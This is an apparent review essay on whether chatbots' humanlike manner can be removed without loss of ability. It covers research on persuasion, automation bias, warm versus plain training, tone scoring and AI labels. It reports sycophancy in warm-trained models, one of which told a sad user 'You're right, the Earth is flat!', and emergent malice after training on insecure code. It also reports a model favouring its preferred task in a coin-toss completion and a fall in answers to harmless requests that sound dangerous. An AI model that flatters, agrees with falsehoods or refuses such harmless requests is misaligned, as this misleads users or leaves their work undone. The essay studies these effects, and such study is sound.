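Studies of other subjects also point to the importance of facts. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which the models persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence, some of them inaccurate. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined how AI argues people out of conspiracy theories by removing possible causes of its success one at a time. The AI remained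 effective when the researchers announced its aim in advance, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of its replies or told it to inform rather than persuade. Only an instruction to argue without facts or reasoning substantially reduced the effect. Each variation had fewer than 170 participants, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not a small contribution from rapport.

It is less clear whether the back-and-forth of conversation matters. In the 2025 political experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found interactive formats more persuasive. But Costello and colleagues found that a single written message also worked if it answered the person's stated reasons. Perhaps conversation helps mainly by letting the AI learn which objections to answer.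 A form with a box for objections could collect them without imitating a person.

A chatbot uses the same ability to persuade when it misleads voters and when it corrects conspiracy beliefs. A company could not remove that ability by changing how the chatbot speaks, and removing it would make the chatbot less useful.

### Unchecked errors and lost skills

People made errors by relying on automated systems long before those systems could hold a conversation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computerised aid that had no personality and was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, the students who had it were more likely to miss the event than those working without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

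AI summaries in search results are a current example, since they appear above the links as a block of text, usually without a name or small talk. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits, which means that few people check the answer at its source. The summary may not have caused the whole difference in clicks on ordinary results, because people may see summaries mostly for questions that need less reading, and not clicking is not in itself a mistake.

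Skills can also fade when people rely on a tool that isn't humanlike, as with the drivers who followed satellite navigation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopies, which marks suspicious areas on the video image and does not resemble a person. In procedures done without the tool, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the decline.

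The same problem arises even when chatbots teach. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to spot such claims themselves. People also struggle to notice when an AI is wrong. In the contest with the debaters, the proportion of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

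### What a humanlike manner could add

Critics of humanlike design can accept all this and still argue that a humanlike manner makes the harm worse. A user who enjoys the company stays longer and hears more flattery, and a user who feels cared for doubts it less. Both effects would matter in the mathematical model, because extra rounds of conversation can only increase the chance that the user at some point becomes sure of a falsehood, and a user who suspects nothing is in much more danger than one who has been warned.

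Some evidence suggests that people use humanlike chatbots for longer. In the randomised experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people sent more messages to the more humanlike chatbot, though the chats lasted only a few minutes. In the chat logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long as others after messages expressing romantic interest. Moore and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may become affectionate. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot told users that their ideas had grand significance, which a chatbot can do even when it speaks like a machine.

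The experiments on advice give this part of the reply mixed support. People rated themselves 0.67 points more likely, on a seven-point scale, to return to an adviser they believed was human. But in the published analysis, a friendly tone did not significantly change their intention to return, while agreement raised it by 13%. A company could therefore use agreement alone to make people more likely to come back.

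The evidence on doubt is also mixed. In the experiments by Yazan and colleagues, warmth made people more likely to accept wrong answers to factual questions but made an argument against experts less persuasive. In the study of disputes, neither a friendly tone nor a human label made people more easily swayed by agreement. The AI's manner may matter more for factual questions, where people have no stake in the answer, than for disputes, where they badly want to be right.

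Warmth could also do harm by changing what the chatbot says. Training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic and less accurate. In the British trial, the steering vector that made a model friendlier also made it much more sycophantic. The study of disputes could not detect this effect because the researchers deliberately kept the content of the friendly replies the same.

A machine-like manner might also make users doubt an AI less. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. They did not assign people to hold that opinion, so the link may not be causal, and they did not show that a neutral tone makes an adviser seem objective. But participants often called the sycophantic AI "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. If a plainer interface strengthened that impression, users might mistake flattery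 for an impartial judgment.

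## Can a model's humanlike manner be removed without loss of ability?

Researchers have made language models sound less human without making them clearly worse at most of the tasks they tested. The changes mainly affected tone, including pleasantries, apologies and displays of feeling. Building a capable assistant with nothing humanlike about it would be much harder, because language models learn their abilities from human writing.

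In the month-long British trial, people found the cold versions of a model about as helpful as the warm ones, which is one reason for optimism. But people can't always tell when an answer is wrong, so a test of ability needs questions with known answers.

### Scoring a text for humanlike tone

Researchers need to measure a humanlike tone before they can reduce it. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduced a score called HumT, which compares how likely a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is after "It said". For example, "Hello!" is much more likely after "He said" or "She said", while a line of computer code is more likely after "It said".

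For a text *s*, the score is:

HumT(*s*) = log [ P("He said" + *s*) + P("She said" + *s*) ] − log P("It said" + *s*)

P is the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to the words in brackets. The researchers use only the first 300 characters of the text and average each probability over 100 runs. A score above zero means the text seems more likely to come from a person than from a thing.

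Because the score is a logarithm, the difference between two scores corresponds to a ratio. The researchers give an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries compared replies from more than 20 models. Preferred replies averaged 0.04 and rejected replies averaged 0.08. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but the correct order is clear from its conclusion.) Raising *e* to each score shows that the preferred replies were about 1.04 times as likely to come from a person as from a thing, and the rejected ones about 1.08 times. Dividing 1.08 by 1.04 gives a difference of about 4%.

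Even this small difference was the largest in the five datasets the researchers examined. But the direction was consistent, and across more than 400,000 examples, people on average preferred the less humanlike replies. For greetings, however, the preferred replies were about 3% more humanlike than the rejected ones.

Texts tend to score higher on HumT when they use pronouns, especially "I", and warm language, and lower when they use long words and analytical writing. Four students judged whether texts seemed to come from a humanlike source. They mostly agreed with one another, and their judgments matched the scores reasonably well, though they already knew the project, which makes this check less independent. HumT measures only tone, so a model that solves a hard problem in dry prose gets a low score. This makes HumT suitable for testing whether a humanlike manner can be removed without loss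 of ability.

### Training a model to use a plainer tone

The same researchers used HumT in a training method called DumT, which builds on direct preference optimisation. That method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, starting from the original model's probabilities. DumT uses only pairs in which the preferred answer is also the less humanlike one.

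The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, on 500 such pairs from three public datasets. They trained another copy on 500 pairs chosen without regard to HumT. Comparing the two copies helps separate the effect of a plainer tone from that of further training on people's preferences. On 3,565 new prompts, the DumT model's replies were significantly less humanlike than those of the original model or the other copy.

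The researchers used RewardBench to check for lost ability. The benchmark gives a model a better and a worse answer to each prompt and records how often the model favours the better one. The table shows some of the results as proportions, with code scores averaged over six programming languages.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary preference training | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
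| Code | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Easy general questions (part of "Chat") | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

DumT improved the combined scores for reasoning, safety and difficult chat, but its score for ordinary chat fell. In the ordinary chat tests, the answers marked as better tend to be more humanlike. For example, an answer that starts "Sure, I can help with that!" counts as better than one that answers the question directly. A model trained to avoid such openings will lose points even if its answers are just as useful. The table also shows that ordinary preference training caused most of the drop. Guessing would score 0.5, so a score of 0.12 means the model consistently favoured the answers marked as worse.

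Style may explain some of the gains too. In the mathematics test, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model could improve its score just by learning to avoid "I". Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky acknowledge that such gains may not reflect better reasoning. The improvement on code is more convincing because correct and incorrect programs rarely differ in friendliness, and ordinary preference training did not produce the same improvement.

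The DumT model seems less useful than the original for harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The original favoured answering them 74% of the time, and the DumT model 49%. The experiment can't show whether the plainer tone caused the drop or whether the 500 training pairs happened to include many cautious replies.

People liked the original and the DumT model about equally. The researchers chose 500 prompts for which DumT had made the reply noticeably less humanlike, and showed both replies to each prompt to three people. The majority preferred DumT for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, but the difference was not statistically significant. One prompt came from a parent who needed to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The original model began by saying how sorry it was, while the DumT model went straight to much the same advice.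 A participant who preferred the DumT reply disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry". Others chose the original model's replies because they were friendlier.

The researchers tried several instructions telling the model to sound less human, but the replies became awkward and "robotic", and people disliked them. A plain manner may therefore be easier to teach with examples of good plain writing than by telling the model to write plainly.

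DumT made replies noticeably less humanlike for only about 30% of the test prompts, and its replies kept some humanlike cues, such as fluency and addressing the user. RewardBench tests whether a model can recognise a better answer, which is easier than writing one. A study that set out to make models warmer provides better evidence about the answers models write.

### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

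The researchers tried to change only the style of the training examples, but the models gave more wrong answers after training. The error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, so even the average increase is substantial.

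The warm models lost the most accuracy when users were sad or mistaken. Adding a sentence expressing sadness to a question widened the gap between the warm and original models to 11.9 points. Adding a false belief, such as that the capital of France was London, led to a gap of 11 points. In one example, a warm model told a user who was feeling down, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The original model corrected the mistake.

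The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warmth seems to have mainly affected their answers to open-ended questions, where they could either correct or accommodate the user.

The most useful result for separability comes from a control experiment in which the researchers also trained three of the models, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives the instructions for both styles. For the cold style, GPT-4o had to rewrite the conversations without expressions of care, encouragement, exclamation marks or the word "we", while keeping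 all the facts.

The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower depending on the model and type of question. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. This is good evidence that developers can remove a great deal of warmth without making a model's answers less accurate. The evidence also comes from larger models than the one used for DumT, and from answers that the models wrote themselves.

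But the experiment also shows that tone and accuracy are linked during training. A model trained to sound friendly may also become less willing to disagree. Deleting the sympathy from its finished replies would not solve this, because any false claims, such as one about the shape of the Earth, would remain.

The instructions for the warm style may explain part of the effect. Under them, the model was supposed to reply like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance and validation of feelings. A model told to validate feelings could easily start validating beliefs too. The results therefore apply more to this kind of supportive warmth than to humanlike language in general. The study doesn't test whether a model that uses "I" or has a name makes more mistakes.

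### Is warmth really the cause?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the damage comes from the training data rather than warmth. The training data are long public conversations on many subjects, while the tests mostly ask single factual questions. Training on one kind of text can make a model worse at another, regardless of tone.

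To test this, they used 15,870 of these conversations to train two versions of each of three small models, one on the chatbot's original replies and the other on warm rewrites. On the tests of trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. The warm version did slightly worse than the other for Llama and Qwen, but better for DeepSeek.

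This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study stayed accurate. They were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones, so they should also have made more errors if the conversations alone were the cause. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on much larger models. Perhaps heavy training on unsuitable text harms a small model so much that the effect of tone is hard to see. Testing cold, warm and original replies on the same range of models would settle the question.

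Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that warmth still does some harm. In another experiment, they used 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely, which largely prevented the loss of accuracy even with warm replies. But the warm training lowered honesty in all three models, by 9 to 23 points, on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Every model scored better on honesty when the tone varied by subject, with warm replies for emotional support and direct ones for mathematics, than when it was always warm. When the researchers rewarded another small model for empathy, it also became less honest and worse at recalling facts, although they did this only once.

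Instructions in the system prompt produced a similar pattern. GPT-4o-mini answered 73% of trivia questions correctly with a neutral prompt and 62% when told to be warm all the time. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave the best trivia score. With Llama 8B, however, the instruction to be constantly warm raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65%, probably because the longer prompt also encouraged the model to work through the problem. A single model's response to a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence about the effect of warmth itself.

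Developers may be able to weaken the link between warmth and bad answers by choosing better training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models trained on warm replies to disagreeable users stayed warm and were less likely to comply with harmful requests than models trained on ordinary warm conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise suggest training on conversations in which someone disagrees kindly, as a skilled therapist might. If this works, a company could make a chatbot both warm and accurate, though a plain chatbot would avoid the problem more simply.

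### The argument from human language

The case against separability builds on the "empathy paradox" that Karami and colleagues describe. A model learns from human writing how to explain a tax rule clearly, but also how to apologise, reassure and flatter. On this view, a developer can't easily keep the useful part of human language and discard the rest.

Anthropic's persona selection model treats an assistant as a character that a language model has learned to simulate, and each training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, and it started to express a wish to harm people. On this theory, that happened because a character who secretly sabotages code may well be malicious in other ways. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, the model no longer became broadly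 malicious, since writing such code was now a sign of obedience.

The theory plausibly explains the effects of warm training. If a model learns to write like someone's most supportive friend, it may also pick up that character's reluctance to contradict people. Ibrahim and colleagues propose much the same mechanism, noting that people often soften the truth or tell white lies to preserve a relationship. A model trained on concise, neutral replies might instead become more like a professional who sticks to the facts. A plain manner would then improve accuracy, but nobody in these studies examined which characters the cold models were simulating.

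Steering experiments give the theory some support. When researchers strengthen the patterns of activity that represent sycophancy or sarcasm in human characters, the assistant shows the same traits. Anthropic takes this as evidence that models use the same concepts for the assistant as for people in stories. It also warns that researchers may find these shared patterns more easily than new or alien ones, which would make the theory seem better supported than it is.

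The theory also suggests that how developers remove humanlike cues matters. Anthropic lists four ways to handle expressions of emotion. A developer could train the assistant to deny having emotions, train it to express the emotions that users like, interfere as little as possible, or give it a standard reply explaining that the question is unresolved. The company doesn't know which is best, but it is concerned that training a model to deny feelings could teach it to lie. The same concern applies to other kinds of training. For example, an assistant that must keep its system prompt secret can honestly answer "I can't say", but training it to answer "I don't know" could teach it to lie in other situations too.

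If this is right, training a model to give plain answers should be safer than training it to insist that it is an unfeeling machine, because a plain answer makes no claim about the model's inner life. DumT mostly follows this approach, since many of its training pairs favour answers that get to the point. But some also favour statements such as "I am an AI and do not have a physical form", so DumT doesn't test the prediction directly.

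The theory might also explain why instructions to sound less human produced awkward replies. Fictional robots are characters from human writing too, and a model told to avoid sounding human may imitate them instead of using the impersonal style of a good reference book.

### Human authors can write impersonally

Anthropic admits that it would not know how to train an assistant without humanlike behaviour. This view comes from extensive experience of current methods, but it doesn't prove that such an assistant is impossible. Anthropic also uses "humanlike" more broadly than HumT does, to mean that an assistant's apparent intentions, beliefs and personality resemble a person's, whereas HumT measures only whether its words sound like someone talking.

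An assistant could therefore be humanlike in the broader sense while having a very plain manner. People write manuals, encyclopaedias and legal notices in a style that reveals little about the author. A model could answer in the same style, even if it does so by simulating a careful human writer. For a user who might become attached to a chatbot, the style may matter more than what happens inside the model.

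Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found that models' replies were less humanlike in tone than people's answers to the same prompts, but more humanlike than ordinary web text. They conclude that the humanlike tone comes from post-training, not from the web text used in pre-training. Anthropic puts more emphasis on pre-training. The two accounts are compatible if pre-training teaches a model many styles and post-training selects a conversational one. If so, developers already have plenty of impersonal writing to build a plainer assistant from.

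Models also behave differently outside a conversation. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, the model continued the text as though the request were part of a data file, rather than replying as Claude. The assistant's character thus seems to depend partly on the chat format, so developers might be able to use a model's abilities without that character.

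However, the character doesn't always disappear when the format changes. In another experiment, the researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers and one that it usually avoids. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model complete it. The model chose the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words. Before post-training, the model showed no such bias on average, so post-training had evidently changed more than the assistant's replies.

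Readers of Anthropic's post on the forum LessWrong questioned how human these characters have to be. One pointed out that training text includes automated weather station reports, so models could also learn to simulate impersonal sources. Another thought "humanlike" was an overstatement, because a model can write a whole file of code in one go without getting tired, and usually starts its next session with no memory of the last. A third replied that a model trained on English text can predict how people respond to moral dilemmas, which a model trained on an alien civilisation's writing could not. These arguments are informal, but they show that "humanlike" covers several properties. A developer might remove some, such as expressions of feeling, while keeping others, such as knowledge of human values.

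### Keeping a plain manner in emotional conversations

Even if training gives a model a plain manner, the model may not keep it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a model's default character corresponds to a direction in its internal activations. The assistant and similar characters, such as helpful professionals, are at one end. When researchers push the activations toward the other end, models seem to stop identifying as AI assistants. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent human characters with similar qualities.

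Ordinary conversations, including emotional ones, can also make a model drift along this axis and behave less like an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* describes the model's position as "somewhat fragile". This matters for separability because a plainer manner is supposed to protect people who confide in chatbots, among others. If a model loses its plain manner during emotional conversations, tests that use short factual questions will overestimate how well that manner works.

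The tests of DumT and cold training didn't measure this kind of drift. DumT's evaluation used single replies, and Ibrahim and colleagues added an emotional sentence to a question rather than sustaining a long emotional conversation. A better test would run a plain model through many long conversations with distressed or affectionate users and measure its tone and accuracy throughout. The steering experiments in the British trial suggest that changing activations directly can keep a model's manner more stable than instructions do, so developers may have a way to correct drift.

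### An AI without a self or goals

Some researchers want to remove more than a model's humanlike manner. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would have no goals of its own and would explain the world without acting in it or trying to please people. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer was.

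Such a system would express doubt as a probability, so it could convey the useful information in "I'm not sure" without suggesting that someone feels unsure. Its training would also encourage flattery less, because it would reward good explanations instead of users' approval. The proposal is therefore a reason to doubt that a capable AI has to be built around a character.

But it was a research plan, so it is much weaker evidence about ability than the experiments with cold training, which tested working models. Bengio and colleagues were also mainly concerned with the danger of powerful AI systems that pursue their own goals, which is a separate issue from humanlike manner. A system without goals might still learn from human writing to say "I'm so sorry", and a company could add a friendly voice to it. And a model that writes like a reference book could still work as an agent that pursues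 goals for its users.

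## Do labels, plainer wording and robotic voices work?

A company can make a chatbot less humanlike and keep it conversational by labeling it as an AI, removing "I" and expressions of sympathy from its replies, or giving it a robotic voice. Researchers have tested few of these changes for their effect on harm. The clearest benefits so far came from telling people something new, either that the chatbot was trying to persuade them or that its answer might be wrong. Labeling a chatbot as an AI usually adds little, because nearly everyone already knows it is one.

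### AI labels

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Beforehand, 494 of them saw an AI label, 497 saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and 509 saw neither. When asked afterwards whom they had talked to, 98% of those who saw neither notice chose "AI chatbot", compared with 99% in the other two groups. Almost everyone could therefore tell they had talked to an AI without a label. But disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion.

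People remembered the AI label better than the disclosure of intent, although the label was less useful. Almost 98% of those who saw the label recalled it, compared with 79% of those who saw the disclosure. The label's figure probably overstates true recall, since 29.5% of people who saw no notice also remembered an AI label. Some people may expect one.

The benefit of disclosing intent seems to conflict with Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, where the AI remained persuasive after the researchers announced its aim. But those experiments could have missed a modest reduction in persuasiveness. The mathematical model of delusional spirals also suggests that it helps to know how a chatbot selects what it tells you.

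Knowing that advice comes from an AI seems to do little to protect people from being swayed when it agrees with them. In the study of agreeable replies to people in a dispute, participants trusted replies more when they were labelled as human, but agreement swayed them about as much under either label.

Labelling a reply as AI-written can also take away some of its comfort. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people generally found AI-written replies more supportive than human-written ones, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, the AI lost its advantage, but people still felt as heard by it as by humans.

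Many chatbots also carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. A post on the blog of the Uehiro Oxford Institute questions whether the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect users from anthropomorphism. A fuller explanation might protect them slightly more. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched a short video presenting language models as machines agreed with slightly fewer self-contradictory answers. But the video lasted minutes and was shown just before the task, and a line of small type that people see every day may not have the same effect.

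### Why people respond socially to something they know is a machine

A large meta-analysis suggests that only some social responses depend on believing that someone is there, which would limit how well labels work. The meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), combined 146 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents, such as chatbots and robots, with how they respond to other people who perform the same role equally well.

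The table gives some of their results as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. A negative number means a weaker response to the agent than to the person.

| Response | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
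| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Trusting the partner, as shown by behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Adapting to the partner, including taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

People were less generous to an agent than to a person and thought less of it, but they confided in it and relied on it about as much. Critics of humanlike design would rather see people confide and rely less, because confiding in a chatbot and following its advice lead to lost privacy and overreliance. Treating it less generously does the user no obvious good.

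There is fairly good evidence that people trust agents as much as they trust other people, and disclose as much to them. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 13 times as likely if trusting behaviour was the same towards both as if it differed, and about 11 times as likely for self-disclosure. The figure was only about three for people's ratings of their trust, so a small difference remains possible there. Only nine studies measured self-disclosure, and the analysis included no studies from after 2024. People also secretly operated some of the "agents".

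The threshold model of social influence, which Zhou and colleagues discuss, could explain some of the results in the table. It holds that believing a partner is human strengthens deliberate responses, such as deciding to be fair. Automatic responses depend on how realistically the partner behaves, whatever people believe. A label changes only the belief, so under this model it should affect only deliberate responses. The model does not explain every result, because deciding to follow advice is often deliberate too.

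People may also be bad at predicting how they will respond. In studies that asked participants to imagine an encounter, they rated the agent much lower than the person on qualities such as empathy and rapport (g = −0.71). When people interacted with an agent, the ratings were about the same (g = 0.08). The imagined and real encounters differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Three of the studies come closer to isolating the effect of believing the partner is human, because the supposed human was really an algorithm. They found no difference (g = 0.00), but with so few studies the true effect could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.31.

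Children show the same gap between knowledge and feeling. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) cites a study in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging it was artificial. Adults in the month-long British trial likewise grew attached to a chatbot they considered more of a tool than a friend.

### Could repeated reminders hurt isolated users?

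New York and California require some chatbots to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, who also led the study of Replika users' posts, and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may not help and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* gives their reasons.

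They observe that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener, so reminding them that the chatbot isn't human might encourage disclosures that deepen their attachment. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, reports a further concern, that these disclosures lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

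Their other argument is that a person who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier when reminded that it is not human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they mention a young person who died by suicide after writing about wanting to join a chatbot in its own reality. The case shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder caused it.

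The claim about disclosure fits the meta-analysis only partly. If people generally confided more in machines because machines don't judge, they should have disclosed more to agents than to people, but on average they disclosed about the same amount. There could still be a minority who tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and those are the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

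Bhat and Long accept that emotionally fluent replies can help lonely or anxious users, but still want periodic reminders such as "I do not have feelings". They think the brief discomfort is worth it because users avoid a lasting false belief. Neither pair of researchers tested a reminder. Settling this would require a trial that randomly assigned isolated users of companion apps to several weeks with or without reminders and measured their attachment and distress.

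The timing of reminders may matter more than their number. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect a reminder to do less harm in an unemotional conversation, and they want research on when to pause reminders. A fixed timer would interrupt someone in despair as often as someone checking a recipe.

### How people rewrite a chatbot's replies

Another approach is to change the wording instead of adding a disclosure. For *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people in the United States to do this. Each participant read four real examples of a user's message and a language model's reply, highlighted the words that seemed humanlike, explained why, and rewrote the reply to make it less humanlike or not humanlike at all. The researchers drew 700 examples from public datasets and gave each one to two people.

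At least one of the two found something humanlike in about 80% of the replies. The table shows the impressions they reported and the main changes they made.

| Impression | Share of replies | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings or opinions | 46% | Remove opinions, moral judgments and direct advice; attribute views to sources |
| Social skills | 42% | Remove pleasantries, sympathy and questions about the user; write more formally |
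| Cognitive abilities | 40% | Remove "I think", speculation and unrequested explanation |
| A sense of self | 38% | Remove "I", "my" and "we" |
| Physical actions | 18% | Remove claims of bodily experience; state what an AI can't do |

Participants also mentioned a tendency to make mistakes, an impression the researchers had not listed. People expect machines to be accurate, so a typo or a wrong sum could seem human, and participants corrected such errors. In all, Cheng and colleagues identified 28 kinds of change, 13 of which they had not found in earlier research.

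To see how the changes combine, suppose a user writes that an argument with their sister has kept them awake, and the chatbot replies: "I'm so sorry! I totally get it, fights with family are the worst. I think you should call her tomorrow, because we all need our sisters. How are you feeling now?"

1. Delete "I'm so sorry! I totally get it". These words suggest emotion, empathy and a self that has them.
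2. Replace "fights with family are the worst" with "Arguments with family can keep people awake". The slang suggests a friend, and the judgment suggests an opinion.
3. Delete "I think", which suggests both thought and a self.
4. Replace "you should call her tomorrow" with "Calling her tomorrow is one option". Direct advice suggests that the chatbot has a view.
5. Delete "because we all need our sisters". The word "we" places the chatbot among human beings.
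6. Delete "How are you feeling now?", which suggests curiosity about the user.

The reply now reads: "Arguments with family can keep people awake. Calling her tomorrow is one option."

The plainer reply loses almost every humanlike cue, but also some of the help. Removing the sympathy and the "we" loses no information. Without the advice and the question, however, the user gets no recommendation, and the chatbot no longer checks whether a seemingly ordinary bad night is something more serious. Participants in the study made similar cuts, removing cultural knowledge from a description of music, an offer to make up a limerick and unrequested explanations of code, though a model can do all of these things. Applying the whole list would make a chatbot less capable as well as less humanlike.

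Some participants thought that replying to the user at all was humanlike, but that the system had to reply to be useful. Fewer participants objected to the model playing a character when the user had clearly asked it to.

Some changes did not achieve even their own aim. One of the model's replies contained a claim to have been a young teenager between 2008 and 2012, and a participant edited it by replacing "teenager" with "AI". The edited sentence identifies the speaker as an AI but still implies that it was once young. Karami and colleagues saw a similar mixture in ChatGPT's replies.

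The inventory is a good source of ideas, but it doesn't show which ones work. Cheng and colleagues found 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's wording, but only five had tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism. Their own study collected rewrites without testing whether other readers found them less humanlike. Even if readers did, that wouldn't show whether users became less dependent on the system or checked more of its answers.

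### Removing "I"

In 1993, Shneiderman proposed removing the word "I", and Cheng and colleagues list Cohn and colleagues (2024) among the more recent researchers to discuss the idea. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study almost always took "I" as a sign of a self. One added that this "could be different someday", and another no longer found an opening "Great!" very humanlike because so many AI systems begin that way. Removing a cue will achieve less if people get used to it.

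A system's use of "I" can affect how people behave as well as their impressions of it. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a system named ShapeBot introduced its recommendations with either "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks". The choice affected how much people relied on the system, as did the choice between "thinks" and "knows". But the name "ShapeBot" is also a humanlike cue, so the experiment did not test wording that suggests no speaker at all.

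A designer who deletes every first-person phrase may also delete the signs that an answer is a guess. In the rewritten reply about the sister, the advice "you should call her tomorrow" sounds more certain without "I think".

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Participants in the rewriting study thought that words such as "maybe" suggested a mind capable of doubt, and one thought the same of "Confidence: 100%". They often removed uncertainty from factual statements, though they added it to subjective ones. Removing doubt may make an AI seem less human, but an AI that never expresses doubt doesn't prompt users to check for mistakes.

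Kim and colleagues tested the effect of doubt on overreliance with 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw a fictional search engine's answers, which the researchers had based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of these eight answers were wrong.

For one group, none of the search engine's answers were hedged. For a second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

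| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wanted to use the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
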